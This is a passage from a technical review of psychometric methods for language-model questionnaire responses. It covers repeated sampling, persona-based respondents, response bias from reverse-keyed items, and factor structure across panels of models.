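Rewording items does not necessarily make their answers covary. If the script picks a new wording for each item in each separate call, the answers spread out more but remain independent across items. If it picks one instruction text for a whole row, all the items in that row share the wording as a condition, like temperature.

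PERSIST also compared models with and without a reasoning step before the answer, at temperature 0.6. Reasoning generally increased the spread between runs, but in most models it also concentrated the probabilities for the answer token. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model writes different justifications in different runs and then gives answers that match them. A researcher who reads the answer probabilities after a single piece of reasoning would therefore underestimate how much the answers vary. In a battery, one piece of reasoning can also influence every answer in the row.

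### 401 runs of three GPT models

Peereboom and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 365 people and to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. The HEXACO-60 measures six dimensions of personality with ten items each, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale measures four dark traits with 42 items. Each model answered 401 times, at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. This produced 399 usable rows for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 387 for GPT-4 and 401 for GPT-4-Turbo.

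The derivation for separate calls does not apply to these rows. The published prompt defines the rating scales of both questionnaires and then lists the statements, so a single reply answered all the items. Correlations could come from the earlier answers in the reply and, to a small extent, from the temperature.

The analysis failed at a different stage for each model:

- **GPT-4-Turbo** gave the same answer in all 401 runs to several items in both questionnaires, which made factor analysis impossible.
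- **GPT-4** passed the preliminary checks on the HEXACO-60 well enough to continue, but the software could not find a solution for the expected six-factor model.
- **GPT-3.5-Turbo** also got as far as the six-factor model, which returned correlations between factors larger than 1, an impossible value.

The human answers fitted the six-factor model only moderately well. An analysis without a fixed number of factors produced seven from the human answers, and most items grouped with others from their dimension. In the answers from both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so an item's wording predicted its factor better than the trait it was meant to measure did.

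Peereboom and colleagues checked whether the changing temperature had caused this by collecting 401 more answers from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures. They again found no sensible structure. That fits the calculation above, in which temperature alone produces correlations of only about 0.04.

On the dark-trait questionnaire, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 failed a check of factorability, which asks whether the items share enough variance for a factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues took this to imply that no underlying factor exists, but their other checks suggest otherwise. For both models, a test rejected the hypothesis that all correlations between items are zero. Some items were also almost perfectly predictable from the rest.

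GPT-3.5-Turbo's mean on each of the four dark traits was between 1.68 and 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 1.66 or 1.67. The largest possible standard deviation with a mean of 1.68 is √(0.68 × 4.32) = 1.71, so nearly all the answers must have been at one end of the scale or the other. The simplest explanation is that about one run in seven chose "Very much like me" for almost the whole questionnaire and the others chose "Not at all like me". All four traits would then be practically the same variable, which would also explain why each correlated with Honesty-Humility at 0.40 or 0.41. The prompt's example of a valid reply used the code for "Very much like me", which may have led some runs to choose that answer.

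Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not validly measure the human traits in these models, which may not have such traits. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because a disposition that stays the same in all 401 runs cannot appear as a factor. They partly anticipate this objection, noting that if a model resembles one individual, its traits vary too little to estimate a structure. But they add that even then the dark traits should correlate negatively with Honesty-Humility, as in people, whereas the correlation in GPT-3.5-Turbo was positive. The correlation need not be negative in that case, because a correlation within one individual can have the opposite sign from the correlation between individuals, as it did for the typists.

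### Calls that hardly vary

Like GPT-4-Turbo, other models often repeat the same answer across samples. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. When asked to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time.

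The model could nevertheless describe the distribution it failed to sample. In a test with five target distributions, Jang and colleagues measured the error as the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average error was 0.03 when one call asked for the probabilities of all the options. Eight ways of asking for one draw per call, including step-by-step reasoning, had errors of 0.43 to 0.52.

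They trace the failure to the probabilities the model computes before sampling. The gap between the two highest logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. With a gap of 14, the second option would come up about once in 1.2 million calls at temperature 1 and about once in 1,100 at temperature 2, the highest setting the provider allowed. Four hundred calls would almost certainly produce a constant column at temperature 1, and probably at temperature 2 as well.

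Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes this worse. Jang and colleagues compared three models before and after this training, and the average error rose from about 0.2 in all three to between 0.34 and 0.54. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for random numbers. In all 15 usable pairs of models, the numbers were less uniform after instruction tuning, and 42 was the most common favourite between 1 and 100.

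Newer models had the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate calls each, and ten of them failed the statistical test on all 15. When the models had to give all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed 7% of the tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this modest gain to the models correcting themselves as they process their earlier numbers, which is another form of carry-over. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that powerful models can generate fairly random numbers if they use a software tool or work through the steps of a random number generator. The spread then comes from the generator instead of the model's uncertainty about an answer.

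Repeated questionnaire answers also often show little or no variation. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 20 opinion questions as each of five personas, 50 times per combination of question and persona. In 57% of the combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times. Kang found nearly certain answers in 17 of 18 pairs of yes/no questions for one small model, and recommends checking for enough spread before treating token probabilities as a distribution of survey answers. Armstrong tested 19 instruction-tuned models and found that, in two thirds of the question pairs, one answer to the second question had a probability of at least 99% when the model was asked that question alone. For such items, carry-over from the first question can measurably shift the probabilities but seldom change a sampled answer.

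A very high intraclass correlation can hide this lack of variation. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, sent 1,200 prompts 30 times each to JEV, a model that returns a probability for every option instead of text. The intraclass correlation was 0.997, because the prompts differed in persona, item and language while the repeats were nearly identical. They used personas rather than repeats as the units of analysis, which avoids pseudoreplication.

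Jang and colleagues tested two remedies. If a study needs only the distribution of answers in a population, they recommend asking the model to describe it. On 100 opinion questions, this had an error of 0.22 against the real survey, compared with 0.46 for pooled answers from 100 personas. If a study needs one answer per simulated respondent, they randomize the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona text in each call, which reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

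Neither remedy supplies the covariance that a factor analysis needs. If the model describes 50 items one at a time, the researcher gets 50 distributions and no rows. Filling 400 rows by drawing from each distribution separately gives the same covariance matrix as the derivation for separate calls, with better variances on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Random changes in phrasing and layout also leave the items independent if the script chooses them anew for every call. The researcher could also ask the model to describe the correlations, but the answer would be its account of how people's answers go together and wouldn't measure how its own answers vary.

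## Personas as respondents

A model that answers one prompt many times gives rows of data that barely differ. Sühr and colleagues found this when they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, without describing any character. At temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, most items had no variance, so they could not run a factor analysis. When they used 100 short personas, such as a vegan who does yoga every day and has a marketing job, the answers varied enough for the analysis.

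Personas also produce covariance between items, which separate calls with one fixed prompt cannot do. The structure of that covariance depends on both which descriptions the researcher chose and how the model turns a description into answers.

### Five factors by design

If each persona is either high or low on each of the Big Five traits, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles, and a complete set contains all of them equally often. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) uses such a set, combining the 32 profiles with 50 short biographies to give 1,600 simulated respondents per model.

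The covariances between items show what a factor analysis of such a set would find. Let z_d be +1 if a persona is high on trait d and −1 if it is low. If the model follows the description, its expected answer to an item from that trait is 3 + b z_d, where b is positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones. Two items i and j from the same trait then have covariance b_i b_j. Two items from different traits have covariance b_i b_j times the average of z_1 z_2, which is 0 because the four combinations of high and low occur equally often.

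If b is ±1 for every item on the 50-item IPIP form, high and low characters give average answers of 4 and 2 to a forward-keyed item. If each answer also varies randomly with a variance of 0.59, as in the earlier temperature example, items from the same trait correlate at 1/1.59 = 0.63 in absolute value. Each of the five factors then accounts for 1 + 9 × 0.63 ≈ 6.7 items' worth of variance, and each remaining dimension accounts for only 0.37. The analysis returns five clean factors with loadings of 0.79, which the researcher could have calculated before calling the model.

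Other personas give other factors. If every extravert in the set is also agreeable and every introvert disagreeable, the 20 items of those two traits merge and the analysis returns four factors. If the descriptions mention only three traits, it returns three. In general, for items in separate calls,

covariance matrix of the items = B Σ_z B′ + D

where Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the described attributes across the persona set, B contains the effect of each attribute on the model's expected answer to each item, and D is a diagonal matrix of random variances. The formula assumes that the attributes add up without interacting. Whoever writes the personas determines Σ_z, and the model determines B. A factor analysis sees only the product, so a strong factor can mean that the model links certain items closely or that the personas differ a lot in the relevant attribute.

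The wording of the personas can also build the human factor structure into the results. Serapio-García and colleagues described their personas with 104 adjectives, most of them from a list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who chose adjectives that mark the Big Five in factor analyses of human ratings. If one persona is described as "talkative" and "energetic" and another as "silent" and "unenergetic", the prompts already group these traits the way the human extraversion factor does.

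That was not a problem for the experiment, which tested whether a prompt can steer a model's scores. When the prompt set one trait to each of nine levels, the scores of 11 of the 12 models closely followed the requested level, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. In the model reported in detail, the other traits stayed fairly stable, although conscientiousness and neuroticism moved somewhat. But the same data would be poor evidence that a model organises personality in five dimensions by itself.

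### Reliable scores without five factors

In their main experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the rating scale, which makes 1,250 combinations. The biographies contain no trait words and consist of remarks like "I like to remodel homes" and "My favorite holiday is Halloween". For each combination, the model rated 419 items from two Big Five questionnaires and 11 other tests. The researchers gave it one item at a time and took the most probable rating as its answer.

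They then checked whether the items of a scale correlate with each other, whether the two Big Five questionnaires agree about the same trait, whether different traits correlate less, and whether the scores relate to other measures as they do in people. Extraverts, for example, report more positive moods. Three of the five models in Google's PaLM family passed, all instruction-tuned and with at least 62 billion parameters. Their scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 on average. The average was 0.69 for the smallest tuned model and 0.05 for the base model, which had no instruction tuning. Among the 18 models in the study, GPT-4o did about as well as the best PaLM model, and none of the base models passed.

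These checks still allow a lot of overlap between traits. The researchers required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations by at least 0.40 on average. For the best PaLM model, the same-trait correlation was 0.90 and the difference was 0.51, which leaves a correlation of about 0.39 in absolute value between different traits. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 0.84 and 0.28, which leaves 0.56. Some of this overlap may come from the prompts. If one version of the rating scale makes a model answer more extremely, all of its flattering scores rise together, as they did when the temperature changed from row to row. The 1,250 rows also contain only 50 different characters.

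Sühr and colleagues tested the factor structure of language models' answers to the BFI-2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered the questionnaire as each of 100 personas, once with each item in a separate call and once with all items in a single session. In people, the items sort into five blocks, with forward- and reverse-keyed items loading in opposite directions. No model's answers showed the five blocks in either format. GPT-4 came closest, and its answers partly separated the forward-keyed from the reverse-keyed items. A third format, which used no personas but fixed the model's first answer in advance, produced even less structure.

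They also fitted a model in which each item loads only on its own trait. Its comparative fit index should be at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Respondents | One session | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

People's answers to a different Big Five questionnaire reached only 0.71, so a poor fit to this strict model does not by itself distinguish language models from people. A more realistic model, with three narrower factors per trait and one for the tendency to agree, fits people's answers acceptably or nearly so. For the language models' answers, the software could not find a solution, although 100 rows are few for such a complicated model.

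Yet the same answers looked reliable. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of how well the items of a scale hang together, was between 0.70 and 0.94 for all three models, and psychologists usually accept 0.70. For k items with an average correlation of r after reversing the reverse-keyed ones, the standardised version of alpha is

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Suppose that a single factor, perhaps good character, runs through all 60 items and every pair of items correlates at 0.4. Each trait's 12-item scale then has an alpha of 4.8/5.4 = 0.89, although the data contain one dimension and not five. Alpha also rises with the number of items. One of the questionnaires that Serapio-García and colleagues used has 60 items per trait, and an average correlation of only 0.1 would give it an alpha of 0.87. A scale can therefore be reliable whether or not the five-factor structure holds, so the two studies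 contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

Sühr and colleagues also found that the models agreed too readily with both statements and their opposites. Without personas, this separated the scores from forward- and reverse-keyed items by 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, compared with an average near zero for people. A tendency shared equally by all personas would shift the average answers without changing the correlations. But the reverse-keyed items did not separate properly in the persona data, so the tendency was probably stronger in some personas than in others.

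### New personas, new factors

*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* started from adjectives instead of a finished questionnaire. It repeated a 2004 study that had found the six HEXACO dimensions in 310 people's ratings of themselves on 1,710 adjectives. GPT-4 wrote 310 biographies, with occupations in roughly the proportions of the 2021 census for England and Wales, then rated each character on every adjective and gave a reason for each rating.

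Neither the five-factor nor the six-factor solution had a factor close to emotionality or conscientiousness. The article favors a ten-factor solution, in which emotionality split into separate factors for gendered words, sentimentality and anxiety, because it had the highest average alpha, 0.73. This is a shaky reason, since alpha becomes low or even negative if adjectives from opposite poles, such as "messy" and "overneat", are scored without reversing one of them. Several factors in the smaller solutions had negative alphas, so the scoring may account for part of the preference for ten.

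A second set of 310 characters gave a more informative result. GPT-4 chose their occupations freely and produced 83 different ones, compared with 272 in the census-based set. Twenty of the characters were architects and 20 were entrepreneurs. The prompt asked for two positive personality facts and one negative one, but GPT-4 wrote mild negatives such as "struggles with work-life balance". Every character gave the same rating to "dishonest", and the same was true of 43 other adjectives, including "deceitful" and "untrustworthy". In the census-based set, this happened with only seven adjectives. Without variance in the ratings of these words, the honesty factor, which had come first in the census-based set, disappeared. The article attributes this mainly to the milder negative facts.

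Other factors remained after the change. Of the 30 adjectives that loaded most strongly on introversion in one set, 26 were also among the top 30 in the other. The overlap was 19 of 30 for lack of conscientiousness and 17 of 30 for a factor about being unscholarly. These groupings are more likely to reflect a stable property of GPT-4, since it links the words in similar ways whichever characters it rates. They may still reflect little more than the words' similar meanings.

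The differences between characters also carried over to other models that read the same biographies. The article compared each character's scores on the adjective factors with its scores on a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.77 when GPT-4 answered the questionnaire, 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.71 for Phi-4, but only 0.22 for the small Llama 3.2. One would expect this if most of the differences between rows come from the text of the biographies.

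*The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (de Winter, Driessen and Dodou, 2024) reports the clearest five-component result. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 personas, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and a few short remarks such as "Quiet person who loves puzzles". A later version of GPT-4 then rated every persona on the BFI-10, a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Each prompt contained all ten items in a new random order, and the researchers averaged ten runs per persona. The items grouped into five pairs, with an average main loading of 0.92.

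Averaging the runs removed most of the random variation, so this analysis almost entirely reflects differences between personas. The five-component structure is also easy to obtain. The BFI-10 has two opposite items per trait, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". A rater who understands the words will rate the two in opposite directions for almost any character, so five pairs give five components as long as the personas differ somewhat on each trait.

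The correlations between traits are a harder test, and several had the wrong sign. Extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at −0.26 across the personas and 0.21 in a published analysis of human data. For neuroticism and openness, the figures were 0.29 and −0.12. De Winter and colleagues then created four more sets of 2,000 personas. The same five components appeared in every set, with average main loadings from 0.89 to 0.95, but the correlations between traits changed, most for film characters and for personas written in Big Five terms. Among the film characters, the standard deviation of psychopathy scores was four times as large as in the original set. In the formula above, the model's B stayed much the same while Σ_z changed. The researchers concluded that the type of persona determines the output.

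### Why the results disagree

| Study | Respondents | Items | Presentation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 50 biographies in 25 prompt versions | 419 | One per call | Reliable and valid scores in three of five PaLM models |
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas | 60 | Separate calls, and one session | No five-factor structure in three models |
| *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* | 310 biographies | 1,710 adjectives | A reason for each rating | Ten factors preferred |
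| de Winter and colleagues | 2,000 personas | 10 | All in one prompt, ten runs averaged | Five clear components |

Differences between the questionnaires probably explain much of the disagreement. Ten items in opposite pairs will almost certainly form five components. A set of 60 items can depart from the expected pattern in many more ways, and 1,710 adjectives can support far more than five factors.

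The content of the personas matters too. De Winter and colleagues' characters are quiet, innovative or eager to learn, which gives the model some information about their traits. Sühr and colleagues took their personas from Serapio-García and colleagues, whose examples include a character who loves mushroom ravioli and whose mother works at a bank. A model has to infer from such details how conscientious the character is, and its inferences may not follow five dimensions.

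Asking the items together or apart made less difference. In Sühr and colleagues' data, the five-factor model fitted slightly better for all three language models when the items were asked together in one session, but it fitted badly either way. Their small sample probably added noise without causing the poor fit. Loadings vary a lot by chance with only 100 rows, whereas de Winter and colleagues had 20 times as many rows and far less noise in each loading. Results also differed by language model. GPT-4 had the clearest structure of the three that Sühr and colleagues tested, and Serapio-García and colleagues found better scores in larger, instruction-tuned models. None of the four studies varied all these conditions one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

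### Personas and the people they describe

A persona study may recover the same factors as human data and still misrepresent how people differ. To test this, a researcher can build each persona from one real person and ask the model questions that person has already answered. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, did this for 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and the importance the person gave to 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and religion, each in a separate call.

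Suchecki and Florès used the same regression method for people and models to predict every answer from the 31 facts. The table gives each variance as a share of the variance in people's answers to the same question.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions of the 15 answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
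| Correlation with the matched person's answers | | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The facts in a persona determined the models' answers 2.4 to 3.2 times as strongly as the same facts determined people's answers. On whether most people can be trusted, the variance in Gemini's answers due to the persona was 1.21, larger than the total variance among people. Errors in people's answers can't explain a gap this large. They could do so only if the typical survey question had a reliability of about 0.22, meaning that more than three quarters of the variance in people's answers was noise.

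The models' answers also depended on different facts about the person than people's own answers did. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation that the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% in people's answers, where country mattered most. The model relied on the fact whose wording was closest to the question. This probably helps explain why the models' answers have fewer dimensions, since a few values that sound relevant to many questions will make the answers to those questions correlate.

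The effective number of dimensions is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix (the variances along its principal components). It is 15 if the 15 answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. It equals 225 / (15 + S), where S is the sum of the squared correlations over all 210 ordered pairs of different questions. Solving for S gives a root-mean-square correlation between questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. A factor analysis would therefore find fewer and stronger factors in the model data than in the human data.

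Suchecki and Florès treat measurement error as a separate issue from dimensionality, but random error weakens correlations and so raises the participation ratio. If people's answers had a reliability of 0.7, correcting the correlations would lower their participation ratio from 9.67 to about 7. The same correction for random variation between runs would lower GPT-5-mini's from 5.31 to about 4, which leaves a smaller gap between the two.

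Asking each persona repeatedly does not restore the missing variation. GPT-5-mini answered the 15 questions three times for 1,000 of the personas. The average intraclass correlation was 0.825, and the variance between runs was 0.098, only 12% of the 0.808 variance that the 31 facts leave unexplained in people.

Adding more random variation to personas' answers would not reproduce the covariance in people's answers, because what a profile omits also links a person's answers to different questions. Two people can share the same 31 profile facts, but one of them has been cheated by a neighbour and gives lower answers to all three questions about trust. When each question is sent in a separate call, the variation in a persona's answers that the profile doesn't explain is independent across questions. The covariance matrix of people's answers has one part that comes from the profile and another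 that comes from everything the profile omits, and personas queried in separate calls can supply only a version of the first part.

For some profiles, that first part is very small. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about work. Each profile contained 11 facts, such as age, education, position and the size of the organisation. A regression on the profile predicted people's answers only 1.0% better than the answer frequencies of other respondents did. The correlations between items in such a survey must come almost entirely from differences the profile leaves out.

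A comparison of two kinds of model suggests where the correlations between simulated respondents' answers can come from. What providers call decision models return a separate probability distribution for each item. The other kind writes all 68 answers in one text, so earlier answers can influence later ones. Of 47 models that write text, 33 reproduced the pattern of correlations between items better than any of the 14 decision models. The two groups also differed in the language of the profile and in how the researchers accessed them, so the answer format may not be the only cause. If it is the main cause, the correlations arise within each run, and averaging many runs per persona will remove most of them.

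Richer profiles bring a model's answers closer to those of the individuals it simulates, but a Big Five pattern can appear without them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports a study of digital twins, which are personas that include a real person's earlier answers. The study varied how much the model knew about each person and grouped the Big Five items by their correlations. Gemma-4-31B produced the expected five groups in every condition of the main personality study, even when it had only demographic facts, although its answers then matched the real individuals' answers less well than with full information. No model's answers had the same loadings as people's in any condition. Loadings differed significantly for more than half of the items, often because the twins' were stronger.

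### Unstable and exaggerated characters

Personas look more stable in survey answers than in free text. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and politics to hobbies, and asked each persona to introduce itself three times. They computed intraclass correlations for seven features of the language. Each model's average across these features ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, to 0.51 for Qwen3-4B. At 0.17, 83% of the variation lies between samples of the same persona, so a factor analysis with one text per persona would mostly describe that variation. GPT-5-mini's intraclass correlation of 0.825 for survey answers shows that the value depends on the task as well as the model.

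A high intraclass correlation is not always a good sign. Qwen3-4B's introductions were consistent partly because they followed a rigid template. The correlation can also be low when runs of the same persona mostly agree. In Suchecki and Florès' data, interest in politics had the lowest intraclass correlation of the 15 questions, 0.645, although two runs of the same persona agreed 92% of the time. GPT-5-mini made almost 89% of all personas "quite interested", so the personas differed little, and the few changes between runs made up a large share of the total variance.

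When Xiao and colleagues gave the personas a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the models exaggerated the differences between personas. Each persona had been assigned a low, neutral or high level of each trait. The researchers measured the gap between high and low personas with Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It was 13.7 for Qwen3-32B and above 6 for every model that followed the assigned levels closely. Differences between groups of people on the Big Five are usually 0.1 to 0.5, and psychologists call a value of 2 huge.

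Xiao and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the answers have in the neighbourhood of each respondent. The figure was 14.4 for 2,058 people in the United States and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, barely followed its personas and mostly gave combinations of answers outside the human range. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly closed the gap. They call this persona collapse, but their design may contribute to it. Unlike the people, the personas had assigned levels on five traits, so a model that followed those levels and ignored most other attributes would give answers with about five dimensions.

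### The case for simulated populations

Researchers who use personas as a population can reply that every factor structure depends on the sample. De Winter and colleagues make this point, and the typing example supports it, since recruiting typists of similar skill made the correlation between speed and errors disappear. De Winter and colleagues add that people's own answers are an imperfect standard, because social desirability and similar biases may inflate the correlations between traits. If so, a simulated population might give less biased correlations, though they do not show that it does.

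Creating personas is only partly like sampling people. A survey researcher decides whom to recruit, but the recruits' traits, jobs and experiences already go together as they do in life. With personas, somebody has to write those combinations. If a model writes them, its stereotypes affect both the descriptions and the answers. Suchecki and Florès kept model stereotypes out of the descriptions by copying the combinations from real respondents, but the models still exaggerated the effect of the profile.

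The evidence is better for averages and broad comparisons. In de Winter and colleagues' study, the model's average ratings on the ten BFI-10 items correlated at 0.93 with published averages from people, although the model's were more extreme. Suchecki and Florès cite work by Maier and colleagues on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated buyers' rankings of the products by purchase intention matched people's rankings about 90% as well as people's own rankings matched on a retest. Suchecki and Florès recommend simulated respondents for exploring ideas, trying out questionnaires and comparing large segments of a population, but not for studying differences within a segment.

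The best simulated samples can also resemble a small human sample as a whole. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each sample from 0 to 1 on its similarity to their sample of 263 employees, combining answer distributions, correlations between items and three other comparisons. The best language model scored 0.813, and the best models outscored a second sample of 100 real people. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that imitates the answer distributions and correlations of the data it was fitted to, scored 0.824 when they fitted it only to other respondents. Unlike the language model, the copula requires human answers to the same items, so it can't be used for a questionnaire that nobody has answered yet. The score for correlations compares only their pattern, so it is unaffected by a uniform rise in their size, which is one way Suchecki and Florès' models differed from people.

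Better descriptions may recover more of the differences between individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite a study by Park and colleagues, who built simulated respondents for 1,052 Americans. Those based on interviews predicted a person's survey answers almost as well as the person's own answers on another occasion did, and those based on demographic facts did worse. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 preregistered studies by Peng and colleagues, in which the answers of digital twins built from rich personal data correlated with the real person's at only about 0.2 on average. Both results concern how well a simulated respondent predicts a person's answers, but a factor analysis also needs the correlations between those answers to be right. Zhang and Ma's twins had the wrong loadings even with the fullest information about each person.

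## Different models as respondents

Persona rows differ because someone wrote different prompts for them. In a panel of different models, every model gets the same prompt, so the rows differ only because the models' weights differ. Of all the ways to produce respondents, using one row per model is the most similar to surveying people.

Several studies from 2026 used such panels, with 10 to 244 models. Three of the studies gave the models questionnaires on human traits and found that those traits explained little of how the models differed. The three reached different conclusions about what did explain the differences.

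### Forward and reverse items

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire from the IPIP to 56 instruction-tuned models: 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones. They sent each item in a separate call at temperature 0. For comparison, they used 20,993 people's answers to the same items.

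They model the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j (θ_i − m) + b_i + e_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait level, k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, b_i is the response bias, and e_ij is noise.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is a respondent's average raw answer to the forward items and R the average raw answer to the reverse items, then

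F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction. Across respondents, the constant 2m drops out and the two products of trait and bias cancel, which leaves

Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias and σ_θ² the variance of the trait. The correlation between the two averages is therefore negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait, and positive if they differ mostly in bias. The sign is informative even if trait and bias are themselves correlated.

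| Trait | 56 models | Without five models that always gave the same number | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

People who agree that they worry tend to disagree that they stay calm, but models that rate the first kind of statement highly tend to rate the second kind highly too.

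If trait and bias are independent, both averages have variance σ_θ² + σ_b², and their correlation ρ equals (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²). The share of the variance that comes from bias is therefore (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, that share is 84% in the models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people.

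The same equations give estimates for a single respondent. The trait is m plus half the difference between F and R, and the bias is half their sum minus m. Suppose a model's average answer is 4.0 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.6 on the reverse ones. Its trait estimate is 3.2, close to the midpoint, and its bias is 0.8. Its neuroticism score would be 4.0 using only the forward items and 2.4 using only the reverse items.

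Bias can account for a large share of the differences between models even when it is small, if the models hardly differ in the trait. Meyer and colleagues found that models bunched near the midpoint of every trait, but they also found substantial biases in both directions. Bias was only slightly smaller in larger open-weight models, and the relation to size was not statistically significant for any trait. The typical proprietary model had about as much bias as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Comparing the models with the average person instead makes them look worse, but this is less fair because averaging over thousands of people cancels opposite biases as well as noise.

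### How response bias becomes a factor

The response equation also predicts the result of a factor analysis. Before any recoding, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and two with opposite keying have a covariance of σ_b² − σ_θ². The models' neuroticism shares are 0.16 for the trait and 0.84 for the bias, which gives covariances of 1.00 and 0.68. All the items are therefore positively correlated regardless of keying, and the first factor is the bias. On a balanced scale, it accounts for about five times as much variance as the trait. The human shares are 0.91 and 0.09, which gives covariances of 1.00 and −0.82, so the first factor is the trait.

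Reversing the reverse-keyed answers, as psychologists normally do before scoring, changes the picture in a way that depends on the questionnaire. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between recoded items is approximately

σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)² σ_b²

With the models' shares, this is 1.00 for a scale with only forward items, 0.37 if a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed, and 0.16 if half are. The bias is indistinguishable from a trait on the scale with only forward items and cancels out on the scale with half its items reversed.

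Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments, adding 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking to the five Big Five scales. Some of the tasks offer a choice between two lotteries. The risky option is A in some problems and B in others, which separates a preference for the letter B from a preference for risk. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

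On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero and alpha was sometimes negative, as low as −0.52. Pure bias produces negative values on a short balanced scale. On a ten-item scale, for each item, five of the other items have the opposite key and four have the same key, so after recoding the bias pulls the average correlation slightly below zero.

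The relation held in ten versions of the procedure, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. Some versions kept earlier items in the context, some reversed the order of the answer options, and some used the model's scores for the options instead of a generated answer. A forward-only scale therefore tends to give a strong, reliable factor in a panel of models even if the models do not differ in the trait.

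### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for a structure shared across many questionnaires. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, anxiety, values and well-being. Each call contained one item, and each model normally answered each item once at temperature 1.

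Within each questionnaire, they extracted the factors or components along which the models differed and scored every model on the first. They then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 50 models by 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. In random data of this size, the first component would explain about 8%. A first component as strong as the observed one would arise if every pair of scores correlated at about 0.46 in absolute value.

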